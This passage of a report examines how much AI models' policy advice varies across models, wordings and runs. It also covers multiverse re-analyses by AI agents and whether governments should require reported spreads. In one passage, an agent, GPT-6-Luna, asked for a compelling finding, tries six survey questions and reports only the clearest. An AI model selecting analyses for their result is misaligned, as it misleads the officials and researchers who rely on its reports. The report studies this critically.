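The model effect is how far a model's average lies from the overall mean, and the wording effect is how far a wording's average does. The interaction is the part of the average for a given model and wording that the two effects together don't predict, for example if one model advises against the subsidy only when the question mentions employers. The run effect is the variation that remains between runs with the same model and wording.

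Each part except the mean has a variance component. The ministry can estimate them from the 200 scores as follows, with invented results:

1. **Run.** It calculates the variance of the ten runs in each of the 20 combinations and averages the 20 figures. The result is 11.
2. **Interaction.** It predicts each combination's average from the model and wording effects and finds that the leftover variance is 10.1. Since each average still contains a tenth of the run variance, the component is 10.1 − 1.1 = 9.
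3. **Wording.** The variance of the five wording averages is 18.5. Subtracting the interaction and run variance that remains in them (9/4 + 11/40) leaves 16.
4. **Model.** The variance of the four model averages is 66. Subtracting 9/5 + 11/50 leaves 64.

The variance components add up to 100, so a single score has a standard deviation of 10. The choice of model accounts for 64 per cent of the variance.

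The ministry had only one run per combination, so it could not separate the run effect from the interaction. Romanou and colleagues had the same problem.

The model component is much less certain than you might expect from 200 answers, because it rests on only four averages, one per model. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 916, compared with 9 to 14 for the run component. Four models are enough to show that models disagree, but too few to measure precisely how much models in general disagree.

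### What more answers buy

Suppose the mean is 56 and scores follow a normal distribution. Because 50 is 0.6 standard deviations below the mean, about 27 per cent of answers fall below 50. An official who asks once therefore has roughly a one-in-four chance of getting advice that contradicts the average.

Repeating the question to the same model would not reveal this risk, because two runs with the same wording fall on opposite sides of 50 only one time in eight. Two officials who use different models and wordings get answers on opposite sides 40 per cent of the time.

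When the ministry averages over M models, W wordings and R runs of each combination, the variance of the average is

64/M + 16/W + 9/(M × W) + 11/(M × W × R)

| Design | Answers | Variance | Chance that the average is below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 100 | 27% |
| One model and wording, ten runs | 10 | 90.1 | 26% |
| One model and wording, 200 runs | 200 | 89.1 | 26% |
| One model, five wordings, one run each | 5 | 71.2 | 24% |
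| Four models, one wording, one run each | 4 | 37.0 | 16% |
| Four models, five wordings, one run each | 20 | 20.2 | 9% |
| Four models, five wordings, ten runs each | 200 | 19.7 | 9% |

Ten runs of one model with the same wording add little precision, because they reduce only the smallest of the three main components of the spread. Four answers from four different models give more precision than 200 answers from one. Once the ministry has measured these components, it can use 20 answers instead of 200 for similar questions and lose almost no precision.

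The best design depends on the size of each variance component. If the variance between runs were 64 and the variance between models 11, running one model ten times with the same wording would cut the risk from 27 to 18 per cent. Psychologists developed this kind of calculation, called generalisability theory, for tests marked by several people. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) applies it to chatbots' brand recommendations to work out whether an audit needs more repeats, more models or both.

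Published measurements mostly show that varying the models and prompts is more useful than repeating the same ones. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three models judged whether 141 chatbot replies were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance and the wording of the instructions for less than 0.5 per cent. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each halved the standard error and took nine times as many model calls. Using five wordings with eight repeats reduced the error by only another 5 per cent and took 120 times as many calls as one judge with one wording.

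In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same calls on qualities such as integrity. On average, differences between the calls accounted for 34.4 per cent of the variance, and differences between the models, including disagreements about particular calls, accounted for the rest. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports that on a coding test, 59 to 95 per cent of the variance in scores came from stable differences between tasks, which repeated runs cannot reduce. None of these tests measured policy advice, so an office should run a small pilot on its own questions, as Messing recommends.

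The example assumes that the four models are a sample from all those the ministry might have used. If the ministry will only ever consult these four, it should report how they differ instead of treating the difference as sampling error. The example also assumes a normal distribution, although real answers often cluster. The 150 finance agents split into two groups, and their average trend in trading volume, a rise of about 1.8 per cent a year, would be close to neither group's answer. Plotting the scores before averaging them would reveal such a split. Averaging more answers will not remove errors that the models share.

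### How many runs to make

The number of runs also depends on what the office wants to find out. If a model gives its favourite answer 90 per cent of the time, all runs will agree about 59 per cent of the time with five runs, 35 per cent with ten and 12 per cent with twenty. "All runs agreed" is therefore a poor measure for comparing studies with different numbers of runs. The share of pairs of runs that agree is better, since for this model it averages about 82 per cent however many runs there are.

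To find rare answers, an office needs enough runs for at least one to appear. If an answer has probability p in each run, the chance of missing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives:

| Probability of the answer in one run | Runs needed to see it at least once, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

Ten runs are therefore usually enough to find an answer that a model gives a third of the time, but not one it gives one time in twenty.

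Accurately estimating the share of runs that favour a policy takes many runs. If seven runs out of ten favour the subsidy, the 95% margin of error is about 28 percentage points either way. Reducing it to ten points takes about 80 runs.

Comparing two prompts takes even more runs. When Alizadeh and colleagues added an opinion to the prompt, Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 out of 20. They would have needed about 100 runs of each prompt to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise of that size, from 10 to 25 per cent.

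### The survival rate of a published claim

When the advice rests on a data analysis, an office can also vary the analysis itself. *When AI Analysts Disagree* measures how well a conclusion holds up by its survival rate:

survival rate = valid specifications that support the claim / all valid specifications

A specification supports the claim if its estimate has the published sign and a p-value below 0.05. The researchers tested ten papers from a leading management journal, which they label A to J to protect the authors. For each paper:

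1. One AI agent reproduces the main result.
2. Another lists the analytical choices and the options for each, between 138 and 266 options per paper.
3. A third agent removes the invalid options and fixes the statistical test before anyone sees an estimate.
4. A fourth runs every combination of the options for the most important choices, and a fifth checks its code.

The ten papers produced 1,755 specifications, at a cost of $28 to $96 per paper. Most estimates had the same direction as the published results, but many were no longer statistically significant.

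| Paper | Same sign as published | Survival rate | What the test found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | The typical effect was about half the published size |
| C | 95% | 3% | The policy applied to whole areas, but the paper's test treated smaller units as independent |
| E | 22% | 0% | The comparison group included places that already had the policy |
| J | 93% | 47% | Nearly all the surviving specifications showed an "effect" before the event |

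Paper J shows why the rate of support is not enough by itself. Nearly half its specifications supported the claim, but 90 of those 91 also found an effect before the event being studied, so the analysis was probably detecting a difference that already existed.

The survival rate also depends on which model draws up the list. A second AI model, from another company, repeated the procedure and reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. Paper I's survival rate was 46 per cent instead of 10, because the second model never proposed adjusting for an existing trend. For Paper H, the second model chose a different statistical test and got 38 per cent instead of 0. The researchers recommend combining lists from several models. But *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that many poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect, and that someone could search an AI-built multiverse for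 the result they want.

A claim with a low survival rate may still be true. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, applied a similar procedure to 324 finance papers, using a looser threshold of p < 0.10. For papers that claimed an effect in a particular direction, an average of 25 per cent of specifications supported the claim. Among the claims they could reproduce, the paper's own specification supported the claim 81 per cent of the time. The figure was 64 per cent for specifications that changed one choice and 47 per cent for those that changed three or more. Gao and Xiao argue that a credible study should not have to pass every check, because some choices add noise or change what the estimate measures.

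A ministry can use the survival rate to ask which choice a conclusion depends on. If a finding about apprenticeships holds only when the analyst leaves out small firms, it is more important for the minister to know that than to know the survival rate.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues' m-value measures how unusual one reported result is among the analyses that someone could plausibly have run:

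m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

If 3 per cent of plausible analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, m is double that share, or 0.06, to allow for results that are extreme in either direction. An m-value compares the reported result with those that other analyses of the same data might have given, whereas a p-value compares it with those that the same analysis might have given on other data.

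The same finding can look quite different on the two measures. Suppose the z-statistics of all plausible analyses have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and a paper reports 2.1. Its m-value is 0.55, so the result is ordinary among these analyses, but only about a third of them are statistically significant in the same direction.

For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues added 20 agents with a neutral persona to the 40 with opposed ones. After review, 4,392 analyses remained, and the total cost was about $100. The researchers compared these analyses with 897 estimates from 42 of the human teams. If the human estimates had been random draws from the agents' estimates, 5 per cent would have had an m-value below 0.05. In fact, 13.5 per cent did, as did 40 per cent of the statistically significant ones.

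Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams. But a human result can also look extreme because the agents tried too few methods and missed a reasonable one that produces it. About a fifth of the human estimates used a type of statistical model that no agent had tried, and AI analysts in the finance experiments also used a narrower range of methods than people did.

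The m-value also depends on which agents' estimates are used for comparison. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding a strongly anti-immigration persona could make a very negative estimate look ordinary, even with the same data and the same estimate.

Gunsilius and colleagues also found a case that the m-value did not flag. GPT-6-Luna, asked for a compelling finding, tried six survey questions and reported the one with the clearest result (p = 0.012). Its m-value was an unremarkable 0.23, presumably because the other agents had searched in much the same way. The researchers then reran the agent on 1,000 random subsets of the countries. It chose the same analysis 79 times in 500 when the result looked at least as significant as the original, and 32 times in 500 when it did not. Correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.030. So although the m-value can show that a result is unusual,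 an unremarkable m-value does not rule out that the agent chose the analysis for its result.

The same calculation works for advice. In the apprenticeship example, a chatbot score of 76 is two standard deviations above the mean and has an m-value of about 0.05. A minister who saw only that score would have received unusually enthusiastic advice.

### A model report of spread

An office can fit the essential results into one paragraph. This one uses the apprenticeship example, and a real report would name the models and their versions:

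> On 1 December the policy unit asked four AI models to give the proposal to extend the apprenticeship subsidy a score from 0 to 100, where 50 or more favours extension. It used five wordings, fixed in advance, and ran each ten times on every model at the default settings. All 200 runs gave a usable score. The average was 56, but 54 answers (27 per cent) were below 50. The choice of model made the most difference, with the four models averaging 46, 53, 61 and 64. The averages for the five wordings ranged from 50 to 61, and repeated runs of the same prompt had a standard deviation of about 3 points. The advice from the model that averaged 46 relied on the assumption that most employers would train apprentices without the subsidy. The unit is checking that assumption against last year's evaluation. These figures don't measure whether the advice was right. The annex contains every prompt and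 answer.

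## Whether governments should require reported spreads or several models

As of December 2026, the White House's three memoranda on government AI, the UK's AI Playbook and Aqua Book, and the EU's AI Act do not require officials to repeat a prompt, consult several models or report how much the answers vary.

### What current rules require

The US memoranda come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for federal agencies. The broadest is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, benefits or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and keep it under human oversight. If the agency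 cannot inspect the model, it can test it by sending it questions and observing the answers. An agency could measure a spread the same way, but the memorandum does not say how many times to ask each question, so an agency could ask each one once and still comply.

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) requires agencies buying AI to test the systems that vendors offer, as far as practicable. Their contracts must let them keep monitoring performance and must guard against dependence on one vendor. The vendor requirement makes it easier to switch to another company's model, but it does not require agencies to consult models from more than one company.

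The third memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), comes closest to addressing uncertainty. It requires language models that agencies buy to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This applies to the wording of each answer, so a model could give carefully hedged answers and still recommend sanctions in one run and oppose them in the next. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documentation. To measure a spread, they may also ask for tools that compare a model's outputs with one another or with those of other models, but this is optional. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, criticised the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate their own performance.

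The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has added its own contract terms for AI, which took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The June draft would have required contractors to disclose which models they used and give 30 days' notice of material changes (Venable, 2026, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*). Such notice would help an agency distinguish the effect of a new version from ordinary variation between runs. The draft also called for regular checks against verified factual sources, which measure error but not spread.

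In the UK, the government's AI Playbook (2025) gives civil servants ten principles, such as knowing AI's limitations and keeping meaningful human control. None of them calls for a second run or a second model. The Aqua Book, the government's guide to analytical quality since 2015, sets a stricter standard for uncertainty. Under it, analysts should make their work repeatable and explain to decision-makers how uncertain the results are. A civil servant could reasonably conclude that an analysis built on a chatbot's answers should report how much those answers vary, but the guide does not specifically require this.

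The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to declare how accurate the systems are and to design them to perform consistently. Its list of high-risk uses includes decisions about jobs, benefits and asylum, but not general policy advice to a minister.

### Which answers an agency has to keep

Checking a spread afterwards requires the prompts and all the answers, including unused ones. US agencies can often discard these prompts and answers. In August, Will (2026) reported on the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. Under the guidance, a prompt is probably a federal record if an agency saves it in its own system and staff circulate it or use it for official purposes beyond personal convenience. An answer that stays on ChatGPT's or Claude's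 servers is not necessarily a record.

An official could therefore ask a question ten times, save the answer that suits the department and leave no official record of the other nine. Material that an agency relied on in a decision is more likely to count as a record, but the official would not have relied on the nine unused answers.

### The proposals

Researchers have made five separate suggestions that would go further than these rules:

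| Proposal | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Disclose the exact prompts | *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*; Carvão and colleagues |
| Report results as a distribution | *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* |
| Repeat the runs | Cui and Alexander |
| Use models from at least two companies | Cui and Alexander |
| Test models before buying or deploying them | Carvão and colleagues; CSIS |

Carvão and colleagues want agencies to document the model, its version, the prompts and any checks on the output. Someone else could then repeat the question, but the record would not show the minister how much the answers vary at the time the advice is given. Testing a model before purchase reveals its general tendencies, but not how stable its answer to next month's question will be. The results also go out of date when the vendor updates the model.

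All five are recommendations for good practice. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* calls for a new norm of researchers publishing their prompts, as they now publish code and data. Cui and Alexander were writing about data analysis. A legal duty to consult several models before advising a minister would go further than any of these recommendations.

### How readers use uncertainty in other fields

A reporting rule helps only if readers use what it gives them. Three other fields already report uncertainty routinely, with mixed results.

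US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which requires analysts to explain the uncertainty in their main judgements. It assigns probability ranges to words, such as 55 to 80 per cent for "likely", and separates confidence in the evidence from likelihood. Some evidence suggests that numbers help. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser gave national security professionals hypothetical decisions. Those who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more willing to gather information first, than those who read vague phrases.

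A spread of opinions can be harder to use than a single probability. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, Barack Obama's advisers put the chance that bin Laden was there at anywhere from below 50 per cent to about 95 per cent. Obama treated the odds as 50-50 and later complained that the probabilities had disguised the uncertainty. He could see that his advisers disagreed, but he could not tell why from the numbers.

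Climate scientists compare dozens of models from different institutes, which is the nearest equivalent to consulting several chatbots. Many of these models share code and assumptions, so their spread is an imperfect measure of how wrong they might be. Some of the newest models warmed faster than other evidence supported, so the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used observations to narrow the projections in its 2021 report rather than simply averaging the models. The IPCC also uses set phrases for probability, which Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested in 24 countries. People generally read "very likely", which means at least 90 per cent, as a weaker claim than the scientists intended. Printing the number beside the phrase improved their understanding.

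The Bank of England's experience is less encouraging. In 1996 it began publishing fan charts, which show its inflation forecast as shaded bands that widen into the future. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024 and recommended dropping the charts. He found that they conveyed little useful information and drew little public attention. He preferred scenarios that show what would happen if a particular assumption proved wrong.

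None of this evidence concerns AI advice, and the intelligence experiments used hypothetical cases. But the evidence suggests that a minister is more likely to use a spread if it is given as a plain number, bears on a decision the minister is about to make, and comes with the reason for the disagreement. A standard chart at the back of every briefing would probably go largely unused, as the fan charts did.

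### The case for a rule

Cost is a weak reason not to repeat a question, since even the data-analysis agents described earlier cost about $10 or less each.

The best argument for a rule is that it would make selective reporting harder. If a model recommends some option in only one run out of five, an official who asks ten times has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one answer in its favour (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The official can then show the minister only that answer, even though most runs would have contradicted it. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* warns of the same danger in research, where AI makes it easy to repeat an analysis until it gives the desired conclusion. A duty to report every run would prevent this, provided the department's software logs the runs automatically. Officials who keep the log themselves could still leave out the unfavourable runs.

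A reported spread also shows when advice is fragile, which a single confident answer does not. A minister who learns that 11 of 20 answers favoured a policy has a reason to ask what the other nine recommended.

### Objections and replies

A percentage can look more exact than it is. If 14 of 20 independent runs favour sanctions, the share is 70 per cent, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The margin is wider if the answers come from only a few models. Reporting "14 of 20" along with the number of models and wordings avoids most of this false precision.

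Readers may also take the spread for the probability of being wrong. If 19 of 20 answers favour sanctions, that does not mean sanctions have a 95 per cent chance of being the right choice, since all 19 answers may rest on the same mistake. The climate research suggests that many people would misread the figure even with a printed warning. It would be more informative to report how often equally consistent advice had proved right in the past, but few departments have such a record, and for choices that depend on values there may be no right answer to check the advice against. The objection can therefore be only partly answered, and it is a reason not to publish a spread without explaining what divides the answers.

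Someone who wants a particular result can choose wordings that produce it. A confirmatory prompt reversed Claude Code's verdicts on immigration but left them just as consistent, so a department could truthfully call such advice consistent. To prevent this, a rule would have to require someone outside the team to approve the wordings before the first run, and the report to include all of them. Publishing the prompts also lets critics try their own. A rule that required only a number would be worse than none, because it would give manufactured agreement some official authority.

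Delay is a more serious drawback than expense. A model can write 20 answers in minutes, but someone then has to read them and sort them into options, which takes an hour at three minutes each. Adding a second company's model can take far longer, because OMB requires agencies to obtain formal authorisation before they operate an AI system as part of their information systems. Departments can arrange access in advance and prepare templates for common kinds of question. For emergencies, a rule could let officials act first and run the comparison within a few days, while there may still be time to adjust the policy.

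Several models can share an error, so requiring governments to consult them might falsely reassure ministers. The earlier evidence on correlated mistakes supports this objection. But a second model is still useful when it disagrees, because officials can then see what to check. A rule could therefore require the department to investigate any disagreement, without excusing it from checking the facts when the models agree.

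### Training models to answer consistently

A rule would also give AI developers a reason to reduce the spread. If agencies compared flip rates when they bought models, a model that always gave the same recommendation would look better, and developers can directly train models to be consistent in this way.

Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, tried it in December 2025 on a small Llama model with one billion parameters. They used pairs of questions about jobs and investments that differed only in whether the person was male or female. The training worked as follows:

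1. The model writes several answers to both versions of a question.
2. A program scores the answers with a reward, R = αH + βF, where the weights α and β add up to 1.
3. H is higher when an answer has higher entropy, a measure of how varied its text is. F is higher when the answers to the two versions have similar entropy.
4. The training method makes answers that scored above their group's average more likely in future.

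The reward does not measure whether the two answers recommend the same thing. "Raise taxes, not borrowing" and "Raise borrowing, not taxes" contain the same words, so they have the same entropy and score as perfectly consistent.

Even by this measure, the evidence of improvement is weak. For job advice, the average entropy was 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women before training, and 4.56 for both afterwards. For investment advice, the gap fell from 0.21 to 0.03. But neither original gap was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and p = 0.16), so there may have been little systematic inconsistency to remove. Of the 51 individual questions Prabhune and colleagues report, three showed a significant gap before training and two did afterwards, when chance alone would produce two or three. The researchers acknowledge that entropy may miss what users mean by consistency and that larger models may behave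 differently.

A developer could write a better reward that gives the model a higher score for recommending the same option each time. This would be useful for questions with a settled answer. Prabhune and colleagues give the example of new employees, who should all get the same explanation of a company's policies however they phrase the question. The explanation the model learns to repeat would still have to be correct.

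On a contested question, training that rewards agreement between runs could hide a disagreement. Suppose that 55 per cent of a model's runs recommend sanctions and 45 per cent oppose them. Repeated runs would often disagree, so an official would see that the case is close. The training could push the share recommending sanctions to 100 per cent and the flip rate to zero. Officials would then stop seeing the arguments against sanctions, even though the model had learned nothing new about sanctions and those arguments were as good as before.

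To guard against this, departments can keep their test wordings secret, as OMB already advises for the data agencies use in independent evaluations. They can compare models from different companies, whose usual answers may differ. They can also change a fact that should affect the advice, for example by telling the model that the target country has no other buyers for its oil. A model that gives the same advice either way is consistent, but its advice may not depend on the facts in the question.

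### A universal rule or one tied to stakes

A universal rule would require the same procedure for every use of AI. It would be simple, and nobody could avoid it by calling an important question routine. But most uses of AI in government do not justify the effort.

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on a rough comparison:

p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the check prevents a wrong decision, L is the loss the government could not recover afterwards, and c is the cost of the check. L is larger when the stakes are higher and smaller when the decision is easier to reverse, because a department that can change course soon loses less by starting out wrong.

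Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check takes £50 of staff time and has a 1 per cent chance of preventing a mistake. If the mistake is in a briefing summary and would at worst be likely to waste £500 of work, the expected benefit is £5, so the check is not worth making. If it is in a sanctions decision and could do £100 million of lasting damage, the expected benefit is £1 million, far more than the check costs. Nobody knows the probability or the size of the loss precisely, but rough guesses are enough to distinguish cases this far apart.

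| | Routine briefing summary | Sanctions recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Universal rule | 20 summaries to read and compare | 20 answers, with no further duty to investigate |
| Rule tied to stakes and reversibility | One summary; save the prompt and model version; check key points against the original | Several models, wordings approved in advance, all answers reported, specialist review of what divides them |

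Under the universal rule, a department that produced 200 summaries a week would have to generate 4,000. At two minutes each, reading them would take about 133 hours, the work of more than three full-time staff. Those staff would learn more by checking the summaries they already had against the original documents. Officials would soon stop reading the extra versions, and might become just as careless with the sanctions comparison.

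Carvão and colleagues draw a similar line, noting that small differences may not matter for routine tasks but can matter in policy analysis, enforcement or benefits. Their results show why the line should depend on the decision the work informs instead of the type of task. Grok's reading of the AI export rule missed its audit requirements. That omission might be harmless in a weekly news digest but would do harm in a paper on whether to repeal the rule.

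For the sanctions recommendation, the department could put five approved wordings of the question to four models from different companies. Some models might recommend sanctions while others advise against them on the assumption that the target would sell its exports elsewhere. Trade specialists would then examine that assumption, and the minister would see both recommendations with the specialists' view. This takes longer than a single query, but the effects of sanctions are hard to undo. Even after a government lifts them, its exporters may not win back their customers, and the target may already have retaliated.

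Any rule that depends on a question's stakes is weak if departments judge the stakes themselves, because those in a hurry will be tempted to call their questions routine. OMB's rules on high-impact AI partly address this problem by listing uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. An official who thinks a listed use does not qualify must explain why in writing, and the agency must normally publish a summary. A rule on reported spreads could work the same way, with a list that includes sanctions, military action and major tax changes.

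But the current US definition would not reliably cover the sanctions example. The list includes the "adjudication or enforcement of sanctions", which is different from advising whether to impose them. The AI's output must also be a principal basis for the decision, and a minister can nearly always say that the chatbot was only one source among many. The memorandum also does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system. A rule meant for policy advice would therefore need to apply more broadly, for example to any AI-generated recommendation that officials give to the person making a listed decision.
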